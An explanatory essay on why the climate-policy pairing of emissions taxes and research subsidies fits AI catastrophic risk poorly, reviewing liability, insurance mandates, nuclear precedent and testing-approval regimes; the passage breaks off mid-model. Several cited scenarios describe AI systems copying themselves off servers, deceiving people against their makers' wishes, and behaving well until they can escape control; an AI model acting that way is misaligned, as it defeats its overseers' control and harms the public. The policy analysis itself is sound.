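# Where the two-market-failure model of climate policy fails for AI risk

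## The climate model and the assumptions it rests on

The two-market-failure model, which comes from environmental economics, holds that a government that wants less pollution should use two policies at once, usually a tax on emissions and a subsidy for research into cleaner technology. Economists apply it above all to climate change, where the damage builds up over decades and much of the remedy depends on new inventions. In recent years economists and AI researchers have compared the risks of advanced artificial intelligence with those of climate change. Some of them have drawn on the model to propose charging AI companies for the danger they create, paying for research that makes AI systems safer, or both. But the model depends on conditions that power stations meet fairly well and AI companies may not.

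### Pollution and invention

The standard account comes from Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2005). *A tale of two market failures* begins with a factory whose owner pays for labour and steel, and so has a reason to use no more of either than the work requires. The owner pays nothing for the smoke, even though it harms the neighbours, so the factory emits too much. Economists call a harm or benefit to people other than the one who decides an externality.

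Emissions are too high when removing one more ton would cost less than the harm that ton would do. Beyond the point where the two are equal, society does better to tolerate the remaining emissions. A government can bring the owner to that point by setting a limit or a price. The price is usually a Pigouvian tax, which is charged on each unit of a harmful activity and set equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that Pigou gave examples of both harmful side effects, such as industrial smoke, and helpful ones, such as the spread of new knowledge.

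The second market failure concerns knowledge. The same three economists illustrate it with a mousetrap in *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment* (2004). When somebody builds and sells a better mousetrap, competitors learn from it, and competition lowers the price, so buyers also get part of its value for free. The part of a discovery's value that goes to people other than those who funded it is called a knowledge spillover. Patents slow spillovers but don't stop them. Because the inventor pays for all of the research and gets only a fraction of the return, firms do less research than would be worthwhile for society.

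Both market failures affect cleaner technology. Few people want to buy it while pollution is free, and its inventor collects only part of its value. Jaffe and colleagues therefore describe it as "doubly underprovided" by markets.

### A worked example

An imaginary plant emits 1,000 tons of a pollutant in one year, and each ton does $50 of damage to other people. With existing equipment, the owner can remove 400 of those tons for $30 each. Removing the other 600 would cost $55 each, slightly more than the damage they do. An inventor believes that $12,000 of research would yield a process that removes those 600 tons for $20 each. The process would save society $30 a ton, or $18,000 in all, so the research is worth doing, but the inventor would keep only half of that, $9,000.

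With no policy, the owner removes nothing and the neighbours suffer $50,000 of damage.

Now suppose the government taxes emissions at $50 a ton. The owner eliminates the 400 tons that cost $30 each to clean up and pays tax on the rest. The cleanup costs $12,000 and prevents $20,000 of damage. The tax also creates a customer for the new process, but the inventor would still have to spend $12,000 on research to earn $9,000, so the research doesn't happen. A higher tax does not help. If the tax were above $55, the owner would clean up the last 600 tons with the old equipment, spending $33,000 to prevent $30,000 of damage. The new process would then save the owner at most $35 a ton, or $21,000 in total, and the inventor's half, $10,500, would still not cover the cost of the research.

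Suppose instead that the government leaves emissions untaxed and pays the full $12,000 for the research. The research produces the process, but the owner doesn't use it, because running it would cost $20 a ton and save the owner nothing.

With the $50 tax and a subsidy that covers half of the research, the inventor spends $6,000 to earn $9,000 and goes ahead. The owner removes the first 400 tons with the old equipment and the remaining 600 with the new process, and emissions fall to zero. Tax and subsidy payments only move money between people, so they drop out of the comparison:

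| Policy | Tons emitted | Spent on cleaning and research | Damage avoided | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Tax alone | 600 | $12,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Research subsidy alone | 1,000 | $12,000 | $0 | –$12,000 |
| Tax and subsidy | 0 | $36,000 | $50,000 | $14,000 |

In a 2010 essay for the magazine Grist, Stavins stated the general rule that two market failures require two policy instruments. He objected to commentators who presented government research funding as a replacement for a carbon price, and he cited several studies that found the combination cheaper than either policy alone. One of them, by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, concerns directed technical change, or how prices and subsidies steer research toward clean or dirty methods.

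The rule has an exception that matters for AI. Where a government will not tax emissions, Jaffe and colleagues accept a research subsidy as a second-best policy, provided that its benefits exceed its costs. They observe that subsidies are easier to pass because a few recipients gain a lot while everyone else bears a small share of the cost. They still warn that technology policy can be an expensive substitute for a price on pollution. But they also doubt that the market would supply the technology to deal with catastrophic climate change, even if environmental policy gave firms the right signals about expected costs. This doubt about relying on an emissions price alone strengthens the case for supporting research directly where the harm could be catastrophic.

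### The same model for AI

Frontier developers are companies that train AI systems at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of their technical effort is capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research is technical work meant to make the systems less likely to cause serious harm, for instance by testing them for dangerous abilities or finding out why they produce a given answer. Governance work deals with the laws, standards, audits and agreements that shape what developers do. The harm at issue is catastrophe, meaning harm too large for any company to compensate, up to human extinction.

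The simplest translation to AI replaces smoke with risk and the cleaner process with safety research. Suppose that releasing a new system adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million, so a Pigouvian tax on the release would be the same amount. A developer who could halve the chance of the accident would owe $5 million less, and so would have a reason to try. Now suppose that a method for halving it would cost $12 million to develop, that four such developers could each use it at little expense, and that none could keep it from the others. The method would prevent $20 million of expected harm, but the developer who paid for it would save only $5 million in tax. Nobody would develop it unless a subsidy or a joint fund covered at least $7 million of the cost.

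The Stanford economist Charles Jones has suggested a version of this pair, in which a tax on GPUs, the chips developers use to train their systems, could fund safety research (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

Governance work has no obvious counterpart in the plant example. The model assumes a government that knows the damage per ton, can count the tons and can collect payment. For carbon dioxide, the damage estimates and the counting methods are largely settled, and governments have usually lacked the political decision to act. For AI, people still have to develop much of this capacity, and that work competes with safety research for the same donors, budgets and staff.

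### Who has compared AI risk with climate change

Most of the published comparisons adopt the pollution half of the model and say little about spillovers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, names market failures as one of four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk. As with pollution, many harms fall on third parties, such as people whom AI tools depict in sexual images without their consent. The cost of developing a product therefore leaves out part of its cost to society, and companies have too little reason to invest in reducing harm. The report also lists competition between developers and unsettled liability law under market failures, but not spillovers from safety research. The other three obstacles are gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetry (developers have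 information about their systems that regulators need but lack) and the difficulty of coordinating slow institutions. A research subsidy might narrow the scientific gaps, but a tax on risk would leave most of the obstacles in place and would require the information that regulators lack.

Faivre and Cen treat catastrophic risk as an externality. Developers capture the gains from frontier systems while society and future generations bear the risk, and developers' decisions about scaling and release don't account for that risk. They also make the unusual point that the possibility of catastrophe already harms people, through fear and through what people do in response, even if no catastrophe occurs. But they think that catastrophic risk resembles environmental risk only "in some narrow ways", and they describe its probability and expected harm as inherently speculative, which makes it hard to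 set a tax rate. They discuss catastrophe only briefly, in a paper mainly about electricity prices, lost jobs and other harms that are easier to count.

A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, draws on Martin Weitzman's work in climate economics rather than the two-market-failure model from the institute's 2004 working paper. Weitzman argued that a small chance of an immense loss can justify strong policy even when nobody knows the odds. The article calls AI "like climate change on steroids" because both risks are global and could be irreversible, but some AI experts fear catastrophe within several years, while the worst of climate change lies decades or centuries away. It recommends rules set by legislators, benefits for communities near data centres, help for displaced workers, and perhaps a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI systems process, to build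 up a public wealth fund. The tax would share out profits, but it would not put a price on risk, because it would charge harmless and dangerous tokens alike. The article also notes that the United States has not adopted carbon pricing at the federal level, which should temper hopes for a harder version of the same policy for AI.

Two papers on AI support the research half of the model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists an undersupply of safety research among the distortions in the frontier AI industry, and attributes it to large upfront costs and considerable spillovers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) derives a related result from a mathematical model of one company that supplies an AI system to several competing firms. The supplier's spending on safety benefits all of those firms, while each firm's own spending benefits only itself. The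 supplier recovers its spending through fees negotiated with each firm, but it may invest too little because the fees don't cover the full value it creates. The analysis is limited to lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and expressly excludes catastrophe. The result therefore supports the claim that others capture some of the benefits of safety work, in a setting where customers notice failures and punish firms for them. Where customers can't do this, the incentive to invest is presumably even weaker.

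Both halves appear together in a lecture by the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), which the Australian Treasury published. Leigh treats the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with the stock of defensive capacity. Companies and states build up capability readily because it brings them profit or strategic advantage, but they build up defences slowly because the benefits spill over to rivals and to people not yet born. Leigh concludes that the problem is the "composition of innovation" rather than innovation itself, which is close to what climate economists say about clean and dirty energy research. He adds that countries can free-ride on one another's precautions, as they do in climate negotiations. He advocates no single policy, so others have to defend the step from this diagnosis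 to a tax and a subsidy.

Some authors who like the comparison also list its limits. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, proposes steering AI with a mixture of subsidies and restrictions, and hopes that forecasts of AI could guide policy as estimates of the social cost of carbon did. However, she expects AI to change faster than the climate, to be harder to quantify and predict, and to divide scientists much more. Steve Newman, in the 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, sees a close parallel in that many sources contribute to one underlying problem, and expects a patchwork of politically feasible measures to matter more than an elegant price. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that both problems lack political will more than technical solutions. If so, the next dollar should go to governance before research, a conclusion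 that does not follow from the two-market-failure model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) considers similar instruments for a different reason. It discusses taxes on data centres' electricity, on carbon emissions and on computation as ways to discourage waste, and its case for them does not involve catastrophe.

### What the model takes for granted

The numbers for the plant come out as they do because of five assumptions.

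The model assumes that someone can put a price on the harm and that the polluter can pay it. In the earlier example, the owner's worst bill was $50,000. Suppose instead that the same expected damage came from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million disaster, and that the owner had $5 million in assets. If the bill came only after the disaster, victims could collect at most a tenth of their losses. The owner's expected cost would fall to $5 a ton, so spending $30 to remove a ton would no longer make sense. Lawyers and economists call such an owner judgment-proof, meaning that the owner can't pay all the damages it could owe and so isn't deterred by the part it can't pay. A tax charged in advance avoids this problem, but someone must then estimate the odds of disaster. Leigh contrasts house fires with extinction. Fires strike about one house in 300 each year, and insurers can use long records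 to price the risk, but there is much less data for estimating the risk of extinction.

The model assumes that research spillovers do good. In the example, whoever benefited from the inventor's work used it to pollute less. But suppose the process had also made it profitable to open a plant in a country without the tax, and that this plant emitted 500 tons. The extra $25,000 of damage would have outweighed the $18,000 that the process was worth at home. A correct tax everywhere would fix this, so the case for the subsidy depends on the tax more than the phrase "two separate failures" suggests. AI developers have sometimes treated spillovers as a danger. Siegmann reports that, as of June 2023, most leading developers appeared to have stopped sharing their capabilities findings to avoid setting off a race or spreading dangerous techniques.

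The model assumes that a clean substitute for the harmful product exists or that research can produce one. Solar power, for example, can do the same job as coal power without the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the availability of alternative technologies among the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, a success. Newman points out that many clean technologies are now cheaper than dirty ones, so even buyers who don't care about the harm choose them. He thinks safe AI is unlikely ever to have that advantage over unsafe AI.

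There are many emitters, and they do not race one another. Stavins favours a carbon price because it influences millions of decentralised decisions that no regulator could make one by one. There are few frontier AI developers, which weakens that reason for a price and makes direct rules or agreements more practical. They are also rivals in a way that power stations are not. A plant owner who cuts emissions pays for the cleanup, but a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, as Bengio and colleagues note. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that firms competing for the same profits could in theory do too much research, since each one's success takes earnings from the others. They set the possibility aside on the evidence that spillovers usually matter more, but that evidence predates frontier AI by more than a decade.

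The climate model assumes that the regulator can measure the harmful activity. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, and fuel records show roughly how many tons a plant has produced. Nobody can measure the risk that an AI system poses in this way. A government could tax something countable instead, such as computing power, but two developers who used the same amount would then pay the same tax, even if their systems differed greatly in what they can do and how carefully they were tested.

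## Charging developers for catastrophic harm through liability and insurance

Courts already make people pay for the harm they do to others, so a government could put a price on AI risk without creating a new tax. If a developer expects to pay for every injury its systems cause, it will take those injuries into account when it decides what to build and release. The expected bill then works like a Pigouvian tax, except that the developer, which knows its own systems best, estimates the amount instead of an official. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that victims can often trace an injury to a particular system and company. Nobody can trace a flood to one power station, so in this respect liability suits AI better than climate change.

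A company cannot pay damages that exceed what it owns. Weil and Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, have each proposed getting around this limit by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Weil would make them pay heavily for near misses, and Trout would make them buy insurance against disasters.

### Harm that customers already pay to avoid

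Many AI failures need no new policy because the businesses that use the systems lose money from them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) analyzes this case in four stages. The supplier of an AI model first decides how much safety training to give it, then bargains with each business customer over the fee. Each customer then decides how much more training to do with its own data, and finally the customers compete for sales.

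In this model, a customer's cost of producing one unit is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training, *a* is the cost that would remain if training were perfect, and *b* is the cost of accidents with only baseline training. The exponent β sets how fast accidents fall as training increases. Suppose β is 1 and a travel agency loses $1 million a year to its chatbot's mistakes, through fines and lost business. Doubling the training would halve this loss, so the agency would pay up to $500,000 a year more for the better model. The supplier can therefore profit from safety even if nobody sues it or blames it for an accident.

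Competition among the customers adds to the pressure, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. Together they generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, though the supplier may still invest too little. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum standard never reduces total investment in safety, although an overly strict one can drive the supplier out of the market or lead customers to give up the technology.

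Now suppose the chatbot's mistakes also cost strangers $3 million a year, and the strangers can't sue. The agency still loses $1 million, so it still offers no more than $500,000 for the better model, because *b* includes only losses the customer bears. A lawsuit or a fine could add the strangers' losses to *b*, which is the economic case for liability. The formula also assumes that accidents are common enough to decline smoothly with more training, which isn't true of a catastrophe that has never happened.

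Trout draws a similar boundary in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorting accidents by size and by whether the victims are customers. Market pressure is weakest for large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders. In one of Trout's examples, a model copies itself to other servers while its developer is still testing it, and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The developer had not yet sold the model, so no customer could have insisted on a safer one.

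### Where the price runs out

Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing other people $5 trillion. The expected cost to society is $500 million. A developer worth $400 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $40 million, or 8 percent of the total. If further testing would halve the chance of catastrophe for $100 million, it would be worth doing for society because it would prevent $250 million of expected harm. But it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $20 million, so the developer has no financial reason to do it.

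Losses beyond $400 billion make no difference to the developer's finances. If the loss were $50 trillion, the expected cost to society would be $5 billion, but the developer's would still be $40 million. No court could collect damages after human extinction. The developer's owners would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but that reason reflects only their own share of the loss.

This is the judgment-proof problem from the plant example, but the harm is so large that even the richest companies have it. Trout nevertheless concludes that it is not the main distortion in the frontier AI industry, and calls this finding surprising. Trout reaches it by considering a smaller sum, $20 billion, which is roughly the most commercial insurers would cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much, while several startups probably could not, at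 least on their mid-2025 finances, and OpenAI was a doubtful case.

Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. At that level, the race for market share and founders' overconfidence seem more important to Trout. That may well be right for a $20 billion accident, but for a $5 trillion one, the limit on what a company can pay removes 92 percent of the price before those other distortions have any effect.

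### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, that victims in most American cases must prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take some reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. A developer that had done all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were likely to fail. Courts also seldom ask whether it was reasonable to build the system at all.

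Weil would apply strict liability instead, under which the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts already use this rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Weil answers the objection that it would hold back innovation by arguing that liability would slow a developer substantially only when the expected damages approached the system's benefits, which is when society should want the developer to slow down.

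Strict liability alone leaves the $40 million ceiling in place, so Weil adds punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's compensation. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects and sue. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the case also shows that the system deceives people against its makers' wishes, and a more capable system like it might do far greater damage. Weil would have the court charge the developer for that larger risk as well.

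The expected punitive damages have to add up to the expected harm that courts could never collect for. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the near misses carry the whole $500 million from the example above. The charge for each one then depends on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Chance of a near miss per release | Punitive damages needed each time | Can a $400 billion developer pay? |
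|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | $5 billion | Yes |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | $50 billion | Yes |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | No |

This developer couldn't pay the full charge if there were fewer than 12.5 near misses per catastrophe. A startup worth $10 billion would need at least 500. Weil argues more generally that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks.

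The best argument for the scheme is that near misses provide evidence about a system's risks. Before an accident, a regulator may have only the developer's word that the system is safe, while afterwards a court can examine the harm to victims, the records and a known failure. But the court would also have to estimate how likely the larger catastrophe was and how much it would have cost. Liability's original advantage was that no official had to make such an estimate, and the scheme gives up part of that advantage. Weil accepts this and wants safety researchers to develop methods for making the estimates.

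The most worrying systems may also give the fewest warnings. Weil notes that a system more aware of its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. And a developer facing large penalties for small accidents might learn to prevent those accidents without reducing the larger danger. In replies to readers of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes that courts guard against this by awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. He concedes that if decision-makers expect few near misses, liability probably won't deter them enough. In that case he would consider requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

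Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes this use of punitive damages as unprecedented and possibly contrary to the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. Trout also argues that it might be hard to find small harms that reliably correlate with the large risk, and that developers would learn little from the resulting penalties about which precautions to take.

Weil doubts that courts would adopt the whole scheme. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on injuries that never occurred. He thinks legislation is the more likely route, and it could set the rule before the first accident. In February 2026 he was still advocating the same combination, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his talk on strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

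Legislators have mostly not taken this approach. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. During the debate, Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove the provisions for enforcement before harm occurred and instead hold companies responsible for catastrophes that happened, the rule that fails in the $5 trillion example. The European Union abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier for victims to show that an AI system caused their injury. Its revised product liability law still applies only to defective products, and a developer can argue that an unpredictable behaviour isn't a defect.

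California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law, but they mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The New York act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Those fines apply when a developer breaks the rules, so they don't charge a compliant developer for the risk that remains.

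Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should play only a supporting role, mainly filling gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers put other people at risk. But he says developers would underinvest in safety research even if they paid for all the harm they caused, since others share the benefits, and he suggests prizes and subsidies for that work. He agrees with the climate economists on this point.

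### Requiring insurance

Insurance can charge developers for risk before a near miss occurs. An insurer estimates what it might have to pay and charges a yearly premium. If safer developers pay lower premiums, developers have an immediate reason to take precautions. But insurance can also create moral hazard, because developers may take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. Requiring insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's demands increase precautions by more than moral hazard reduces them.

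*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out a mandate meant to pass this test. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more, from an insurer with a high financial-strength rating. Developers couldn't use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company and has little reason to be strict with it.

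Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell so much cover. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers failed to agree, the government would compel insurance companies to offer the cover jointly. Either way, one specialised insurer would probably serve the whole frontier industry. It could inspect developers, borrow their engineers and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate for about $100 million of cover, which would let insurers exclude catastrophes and let the largest companies insure themselves.

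Insurers are a long way from offering such cover. As of late 2025, according to Trout, ordinary business policies probably covered most small AI accidents, usually because the wording didn't mention AI. Insurers had begun to remove this cover, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing new exclusions for generative AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also cites efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from corporate liability policies. Existing policies already offered hardly any cover for catastrophes, because they almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and infrastructure failure.

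Judging by the prices Trout reports, insurers are uneasy about covering AI catastrophes. A typical policy against cyberattacks costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent of the maximum payout per year. Insurers suggested to Trout that cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6 to 10 percent, and might be available only up to a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects that nobody would sell a policy much above $500 million.

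Even a well-designed insurance mandate adds little to what a developer expects to pay for the worst outcomes. For the 1-in-10,000 catastrophe, the expected payout is $200,000 on a $2 billion policy and $2 million on a $20 billion policy. With the larger policy, a developer worth $400 billion would face an expected cost of $42 million instead of $40 million, while the expected cost to society would be $500 million. The premium would be higher than the expected payout for this catastrophe because the policy would also cover smaller, more likely disasters, but it wouldn't rise with losses above the policy limit.

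The stronger defence of insurance is that insurers can demand precautions. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, doubt that insurers could tell which AI developers are riskier. Trout accepts that this would be difficult but replies that insurers can set conditions without pricing the risk precisely. Those that cover cyberattacks, for example, may refuse customers who don't use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. An insurer could also base its premium on a simple measure such as the scale of a developer's operations. This wouldn't reward careful work, but it would discourage developers from expanding too fast.

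Weil also favours compulsory insurance, partly because it would add a more cautious decision-maker. A developer who thought a catastrophe impossible would still have to persuade an insurer to cover a system before training or releasing it. This is an advantage over liability alone, which deters only people who believe they might have to pay.

But an insurer that covers only the first $2 billion of losses has a financial reason to demand only precautions that reduce those losses. These precautions would also lower the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe if the same failures cause both. Trout states this assumption, and Weil's near-miss damages depend on a very similar one. If the worst catastrophes have different causes, neither proposal gives anyone much reason to look for those causes. Trout's employer could gain business from a mandate, although it did not fund the research.

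### What nuclear insurance shows

The closest precedent is nuclear power. Electricity companies in the United States largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and in 1957 Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act. The act settled who would be liable for an accident, required operators to carry insurance and capped what they could owe. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers now pay about the first $500 million, the reactor operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government stands behind the rest.

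The record supports some of Trout's hopes. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that provides the first layer, inspects each site and can add a surcharge to the premium. Its ratings correlate with the government regulator's safety findings. Trout also cites a 1981 study that inferred from the premiums how likely insurers thought an accident was. They seemed to expect one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. So insurers can sometimes judge a rare danger better than officials, even with few accidents to learn from.

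Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 11, 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Insurers could be prepared or unprepared for an AI catastrophe, depending on whether anyone had described it in advance.

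Nuclear insurers also limit their cover, and the American pool's maximum has hardly risen since 1957 after adjusting for inflation. If the same layers of cover applied to the $5 trillion catastrophe, private sources would cover about $13.5 billion, or 0.27 percent of the loss. Weil therefore thinks the nuclear model suits a government that mainly wants to compensate victims but is a poor fit for preventing catastrophe. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced AI safe.

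Commentators disagree about what the act did for nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits it with nurturing the industry, while Weil says the liability system and later safety rules together almost entirely stifled the industry. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards the regime as a success but does not claim that insurance could fully replace regulation. Nuclear power had a safety regulator throughout, so its record can't show what insurance would have achieved alone.

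*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government could ask for premiums, security measures and openness in return for covering the top layer. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government charge developers risk-based premiums for disasters that no company will insure. In the example, a fair premium for the loss above the developer's $400 billion would be $460 million, which closes the gap. For extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, so the premium would be purely a Pigouvian tax.

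A government guarantee with no such charge would make matters worse. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits. The guarantee therefore depends on setting the right premium, which would require someone in government to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help, but only after considerable work.

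### Testing and approval instead of a price

Even a developer with unlimited money might not respond to liability as intended, because it might think the danger is smaller than the regulator does. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the developer believes it is 1 in a million. If the developer could pay in full, its expected liability would be $5 million by its own estimate and $500 million by the regulator's. If it had only $400 billion to lose, it would expect to pay $400,000.

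Guerreiro and colleagues study disagreement of this kind in a model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release a system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator can't observe exactly how optimistic.

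Charging developers after the harm fails because an optimistic developer expects a small bill. Charging in advance avoids this because the regulator uses its own estimate of the harm. But to produce the best decision, the rate must also correct for the developer's beliefs, and an optimist needs a higher rate than a pessimist. If the regulator asked developers what they believed, all of them would have a reason to claim to be pessimists. A tax can still stop a harmful system in the second period by taking all the revenue, but no single rate in the first period can lead every developer to run a test of the right size.

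Guerreiro and colleagues propose that, when the danger is uncertain enough, the regulator directly limit the number of users in the first period, then approve or forbid wider release after seeing the results. Suppose each user gains $100 from a system, and each user's activity is expected to cost everyone else $150. Immediate release to ten million people would be a mistake. A test on 10,000 people would have an expected net cost of $500,000, but it would be worth running if it had a one-in-ten chance of showing that the harm was only $20 per user, because release to all ten million people would then bring a net gain of $800 million. The regulator can set these limits without knowing what the developer believes.

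The result still holds under limited liability, which the model represents by capping the tax in each period at the developer's sales revenue. The paper's earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows that when the charge comes after the harm, the developer's payoff exceeds society's by the expected damage above the cap. In the $5 trillion example, with the developer's worth as the cap, that excess is again $460 million. A charge in advance still leads to the right decision about final release, because a developer that would lose all its revenue to the tax prefers to withdraw. It fails in the testing period, when the cap keeps the tax too low and the developer tends to include too many people in its tests.

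Testing and approval still works when developers' liability is capped, because it does not rely on payments from them. The formal analysis covers only the case in which the developer and regulator share the same beliefs, but disagreement would probably not change this point. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that limited liability strengthens the case for acting before release, through approval, compulsory insurance or an upfront tax. They add that charging developers after harm occurs can work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two disagree little and courts can enforce the damages.

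The approval rule also has a weakness when the harm is catastrophic. The model assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. That is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but not for Trout's example of a system that escapes during testing, where a single copy could cause a catastrophe. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw the system after the first period. For an irreversible release, Guerreiro and colleagues have a simpler rule, which allows the release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. The regulator would then need to estimate the expected harm before anyone had used the system, just as it would to set a tax.

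## A calculation of how much to spend on reducing the risk

To set a tax or approve a release, a government has to estimate how much danger one particular system adds. It could first ask how much society should spend to reduce the danger, whatever its source. Economists have long answered such questions for road safety and air pollution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who suggested the chip tax, applies their method to human extinction. His estimates of what to spend are large even when he counts only people already alive.

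### From one life to a share of GDP

The method uses the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. Suppose each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to escape a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use when writing safety rules.

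At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5 percent. If the danger were ten years away, the yearly figure would double.

Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, but the response shows that a rich country will bear a cost of this size to avoid deaths. Many AI experts put the risk from AI higher than 0.3 percent.

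Leaving out future generations makes the argument easier for a government to accept. Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that counting everyone who might ever live would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which no democratic government could adopt as policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Leaving out future generations also avoids a dispute about discounting. Andrew Leigh observes, in his lecture on extinction published by the Australian Treasury, that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years.

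### The model

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, but real spending might remove only part of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which one representative person stands for all of society. This person divides income *y* between consumption and an amount *x* spent on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either dies out, with probability δ(*x*), or survives. The person chooses *x* to maximise

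*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

Here *u* is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, *V* is the value of the rest of life afterwards, and β discounts *V* because it comes later. Spending should rise until the last dollar of consumption given up is worth as much as the safety it buys.

The risk falls with spending according to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. The number α sets how fast the removable part shrinks. Jones chooses α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on the problem.

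| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

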